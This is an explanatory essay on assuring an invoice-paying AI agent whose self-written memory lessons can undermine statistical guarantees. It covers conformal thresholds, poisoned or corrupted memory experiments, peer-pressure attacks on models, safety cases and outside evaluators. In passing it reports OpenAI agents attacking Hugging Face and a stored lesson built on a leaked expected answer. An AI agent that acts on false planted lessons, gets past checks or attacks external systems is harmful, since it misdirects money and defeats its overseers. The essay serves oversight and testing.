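Their method splits an answer into separate claims and scores each one, for example by sampling five more answers and counting how many contain the same claim. It then deletes every claim that scores below a threshold. To set the threshold, people check the claims in answers to past questions and find, for each answer, the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims.

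With 99 past questions, this gives 99 thresholds. For answers free of false claims 90% of the time, the method uses the 90th smallest. If the new question is of the same kind as the others, the threshold it needs is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is a 90% chance that the chosen threshold is high enough. In general, with n past cases and a permitted error rate α, the method takes the threshold whose rank is

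(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and the chance that the new answer contains no false claim is at least 1 − α.

This guarantee holds even if the scores are random, because the method then deletes more of the answer, and an empty answer counts as correct. An agent's doubts about its own work can therefore contribute to a guarantee, as long as people's checks on past cases determine how much weight those doubts get.

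With useful scores, the method can keep much of the text. On biographies, it raised the share of GPT-4's answers with no false claims from under a third to about 80%, while keeping roughly half of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it deleted his date of birth and some award nominations but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. Mohri and Hashimoto used only 50 questions per dataset. They repeatedly split these at random, using 25 to set the threshold and 25 to test it. The results matched the target on average but had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation is noise from the small test set.

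For the invoice agent, asking a clerk is equivalent to giving an empty answer. A 1% guarantee then means the agent wrongly pays at most 1% of all the invoices it receives. If it pays only a tenth of them and sends the rest to a clerk, up to 10% of its payments could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends these methods to reasoning steps that depend on one another, where deleting one step can leave a later one without support. For agents, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that accurate confidence at each step doesn't give accurate confidence in the whole run. The chance that a whole run is right also depends on whether errors are independent or clustered in a few runs.

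### Why can a growing memory break the guarantee?

Conformal guarantees assume that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The invoices may well meet this assumption while the agent's scores do not, because its memory changes. Suppose the company sets the threshold when the agent's memory is empty. Six months later, the agent reads 40 lessons before it scores an invoice. The lesson about bank details may now make an unfamiliar account number raise the agent's confidence instead of lowering it, so that the old threshold lets the payment through.

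The closest experiment tested the effect of other models' answers instead of lessons. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) had four small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions. They set a threshold so that the options above it included the right answer 90% of the time. This fell to 74% when they asked the same kinds of questions with an invented conversation in the prompt, in which several "peers" all gave the same wrong answer. When the peers disagreed with one another or were all right, it was about 94%.

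Hu and Su also combined the four models into one system. The loss was larger than average on questions where this system had been unsure but just confident enough to include the right answer. On these questions, the false peers reduced the figure from 87% to 47%.

They also tested a rule that resembles the invoice agent's choice between paying and asking a clerk. The system acts if only one option is above the threshold and otherwise asks a person. On questions where the peers had changed the top answer from right to wrong, the combined system acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time, and the largest single model, Qwen2.5-32B, did so 71% of the time. An agent that trusts a false lesson could similarly become confident enough to pay without asking a clerk.

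Some methods can adjust for a change in the mix of cases, as might happen if the company bought from more foreign suppliers. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proves a guarantee for one such method, provided a classifier estimates the type of case accurately enough. But a new lesson can change the agent's scores on the same invoices, and Hu and Su found that standard adjustments don't correct for that kind of change.

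The company can freeze the memory, or it can set a new threshold whenever the memory changes. Setting a new threshold requires new invoices, because the agent may do unusually well on those it has already learned from. If the agent updated its memory every week and each new threshold required 99 invoices, clerks would have to check more than 5,000 invoices a year, about a tenth of the total.

### Does the lesson itself help?

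A guarantee about failures doesn't show whether the agent would fail more or less often without its reflections. To find out, testers can start the agent several times from the same saved state and change only the lesson:

| What the agent reads instead of its lesson | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The lesson's total effect |
| An irrelevant note of the same length | The effect beyond that of having extra text |
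| A plausible lesson from another task | The effect of this lesson's particular content |

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) made such a comparison in four environments. The experimenters paused each run just after software replaced the agent's conversation history, then continued it with the agent's memory files intact, blank or swapped for files of similar length from another task. Blank files lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points, and swapped files by 11.5. The agents clearly used what they had saved, but the files carried information across a break in the same task, so the result may not apply to lessons from earlier tasks.

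Zhao and colleagues also tried an "empty" version that removed the content of past runs but kept headings such as "Here are two examples of successful trajectories". This is useful because a model might work more carefully just from being told that examples follow.

A model can easily dismiss an irrelevant note, so the swapped lesson is often the more demanding comparison. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent rewrote its text memory overnight, and the experimenters corrupted some of the material it worked from. The agent lost 8 points overnight with clean material, 14 when random text replaced 40% of it, and 21 when the same share contained plausible wrong details. The agent's memory contained 112 notes marking material as corrupted in one run with random text, but only one such note in a run with wrong details.

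Comparing an agent before and after an update is weaker evidence, because several things usually change together. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to find popular code repositories on a website. The model that wrote its lessons was shown the expected answer to one task, "N/A", and stored advice to return N/A when no repository had enough stars. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson, answered N/A and failed all eight attempts at each, although suitable repositories existed. A later version stored a proper search procedure and succeeded every time. But that version both hid the expected answers and excluded lucky successes, and *Hippo* acknowledges that the comparison can't show which change mattered.

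Detecting a small improvement takes many runs. If a lesson raises the success rate from 90% to 93%, testers need about 1,350 independent runs with the lesson and 1,350 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A lesson can also be unacceptable even if it helps on most tasks. Suppose 98 out of 100 changes to suppliers' bank details are genuine. If the invoice agent follows its lesson and pays all 100 without a phone call, it is faster and 98% accurate, but it sends two payments to criminals. The test has to measure the money lost as well as the number of correct decisions.

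### Long histories and outside evaluators

Testing lessons one at a time doesn't show what they do in combination, so testers also have to let the agent build up its memory over hundreds of tasks, then start again from an empty memory with the tasks in another order. If 20 such histories of 1,000 invoices each contain no wrong payments, then at 95% confidence, up to 14% of histories could still include one. At that rate, the chance of 20 clean histories would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. Only the histories are independent, so counting all 20,000 invoices as independent runs would make the agent look far safer than the evidence supports.

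The testers should also report results from late steps separately. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that averaging over all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only near the end. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. A single average over a long history of invoices could hide a similar problem.

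Developers have an interest in good results, so evidence from outside evaluators is more credible, provided that the evaluators can see enough and publish what they find. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models from inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

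Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. These assessments concern models during training and internal use, not a customer's invoice agent, but a company buying such an agent could ask about the same terms, especially whether the developer can block a bad result.

### Connecting the evidence: safety cases

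Test results need an argument that connects them to a decision. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power call this argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why their most advanced systems are safe enough.

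A safety case for the invoice agent might include the following argument that wrong payments will cost at most $25,000 a year on average. The payment program sends every invoice above $5,000 to a clerk, so one wrong payment costs at most $5,000. A test of 30,000 clean runs supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, or five wrong payments a year, for a total of at most $25,000.

Setting out the argument this way shows where it could fail. If the agent stores a new lesson after the test, the test no longer supports the figure of 1 in 10,000, or the $25,000 figure, which depends on it. The $5,000 limit still holds because it depends on the payment program, not on the agent's memory.

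OpenAI adopted the idea of safety cases after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The paper calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

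The guidelines cover the model's training, the barriers that contain it and the monitoring of its actions. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), another team member has to look for flaws in the case and write a dissent, which the people running the training have to answer. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, the company has to be ready to pause the affected runs immediately.

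Those rules would also suit the invoice agent. Someone paid to attack its safety case would probably read the stored lessons and single out the one about bank details. However, OpenAI wrote the guidelines for training, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) notes that they don't cover deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to its next stage of use.

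In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good list to aim for, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries in part that they rely on listing risks, since a list can omit a danger nobody has thought of. This objection is stronger for an agent that can write and run its own code than for one that can only submit payments to a strict program, because people can list most of what the payment agent can do.

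### Could developers prove that an agent is safe?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification within that model.

One argument for requiring strong evidence of safety is that society already expects it for critical infrastructure, and AI systems may soon be at least as critical. On this view, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety with evidence that justifies high confidence. A proof is attractive here because it could cover every lesson an agent might write, which no finite number of test runs can do.

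The main objection is that the world is hard to specify. To prove that an agent "pays only genuine invoices", a developer would need a mathematical description of what makes an invoice genuine, covering hacked supplier accounts, dishonest employees and disputes over damaged goods. If the description left out hacked accounts, the agent could still pay a criminal even if the proof were flawless. Probabilities can represent some of this uncertainty, but then the guarantee depends on those probabilities being right.

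Narrower properties are much easier to prove. The payment program could come with a proof that it never pays an account outside the approved list, never pays the same invoice number twice and never exceeds a daily total. Proving these properties doesn't require a theory of fraud, because they concern only a small program and its records. But if a criminal persuades a clerk to approve a false account, the program will still pay it. And if the company normally pays $60,000 a day, the daily limit has to be at least that high, so the agent could misdirect a whole day's payments every day until someone noticed, without violating any of the proven properties.

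A proven limit on the damage an agent can do therefore works best alongside statistical evidence. The limit holds even if the agent's memory is full of false lessons, and tests show how often the agent makes mistakes within that limit.

### What would the invoice agent need?

The company could give the agent more freedom in stages. The test sizes below are reasonable for 50,000 invoices a year, but a company with larger invoices or smaller reserves should require larger tests.

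| What the agent may do | Evidence about failures | Average wrong decisions a year, at most | Rules for lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise a clerk | 300 clean runs, and a test of agent and clerk together | 500, before the clerk's check | The agent may store lessons, and clerks can read and delete them |
| Take reversible actions | 3,000 clean runs, and a test of how often people catch and undo mistakes | 50 | Each lesson passes a comparison test, and the memory stays frozen between reviews |
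| Pay without supervision | 30,000 clean runs, several hundred planted frauds, proved limits on payments and an outside review of the safety case | 5 | New lessons can stop a payment but can't cause one |

If the agent only advises, the company has to test the clerk as well. A clerk who sees good advice for months may stop reading the invoices. The company can plant bad recommendations and count how many the clerk rejects. If the agent makes 500 bad recommendations a year, a clerk who rejects 90% of them lets through 50 wrong payments, and one who rejects half lets through 250. The clerk also needs to see the original invoice and the bank file, because the agent's written reasons may leave out what drove its recommendation. The agent's memory can grow at this stage, but the 300 runs will then no longer support the table's figure of 500, so the company should keep sampling the advice.

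Reversible actions include putting an invoice on hold, asking a supplier for a missing document, and scheduling a payment that a clerk can cancel within three days. A scheduled payment is reversible only if someone notices the mistake in time. If clerks check a random tenth of scheduled payments, about nine out of ten wrong ones will still go out, so the company should demand the same evidence it would need to let the agent make payments unsupervised.

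At this stage, the company also needs the agent's original records to investigate mistakes. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), experimenters altered an agent's working memory during runs that had otherwise succeeded. When they altered a fact after the agent had cleared its conversation history, it never recovered. While the history was still available, the agent could compare its memory against it, although it didn't always notice the change. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can edit them. With such a record, a clerk who doubted the lesson about bank details could find the phone call that made the original payment safe.

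Letting the agent pay invoices unsupervised requires the most evidence. Collecting 30,000 runs from the company's own invoices would take more than seven months. During that time, the agent could make its decisions while clerks continued to control the money, but it couldn't learn from these runs, because learning would make it a different agent from the one being tested. The company would have to repeat the test after every new lesson.

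It can avoid this by running two copies of the agent. One has the frozen memory that passed the test, and only this copy can propose a payment. The other reads the new lessons and can send a proposed payment to a clerk, but it can't propose or alter payments. Every payment that goes out without a clerk is then one the tested copy would have made on its own. New lessons therefore can't increase the number of wrong payments per 10,000 invoices, and the original bound still holds as long as new invoices resemble those in the test.

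This design creates extra work for clerks, since a false lesson could stop many good payments. The company therefore has to track how many invoices the second copy sends them. The lesson "use the details on the invoice" couldn't redirect any money under this design, while a better lesson from the same event, "phone the supplier before paying a changed account", would still work.
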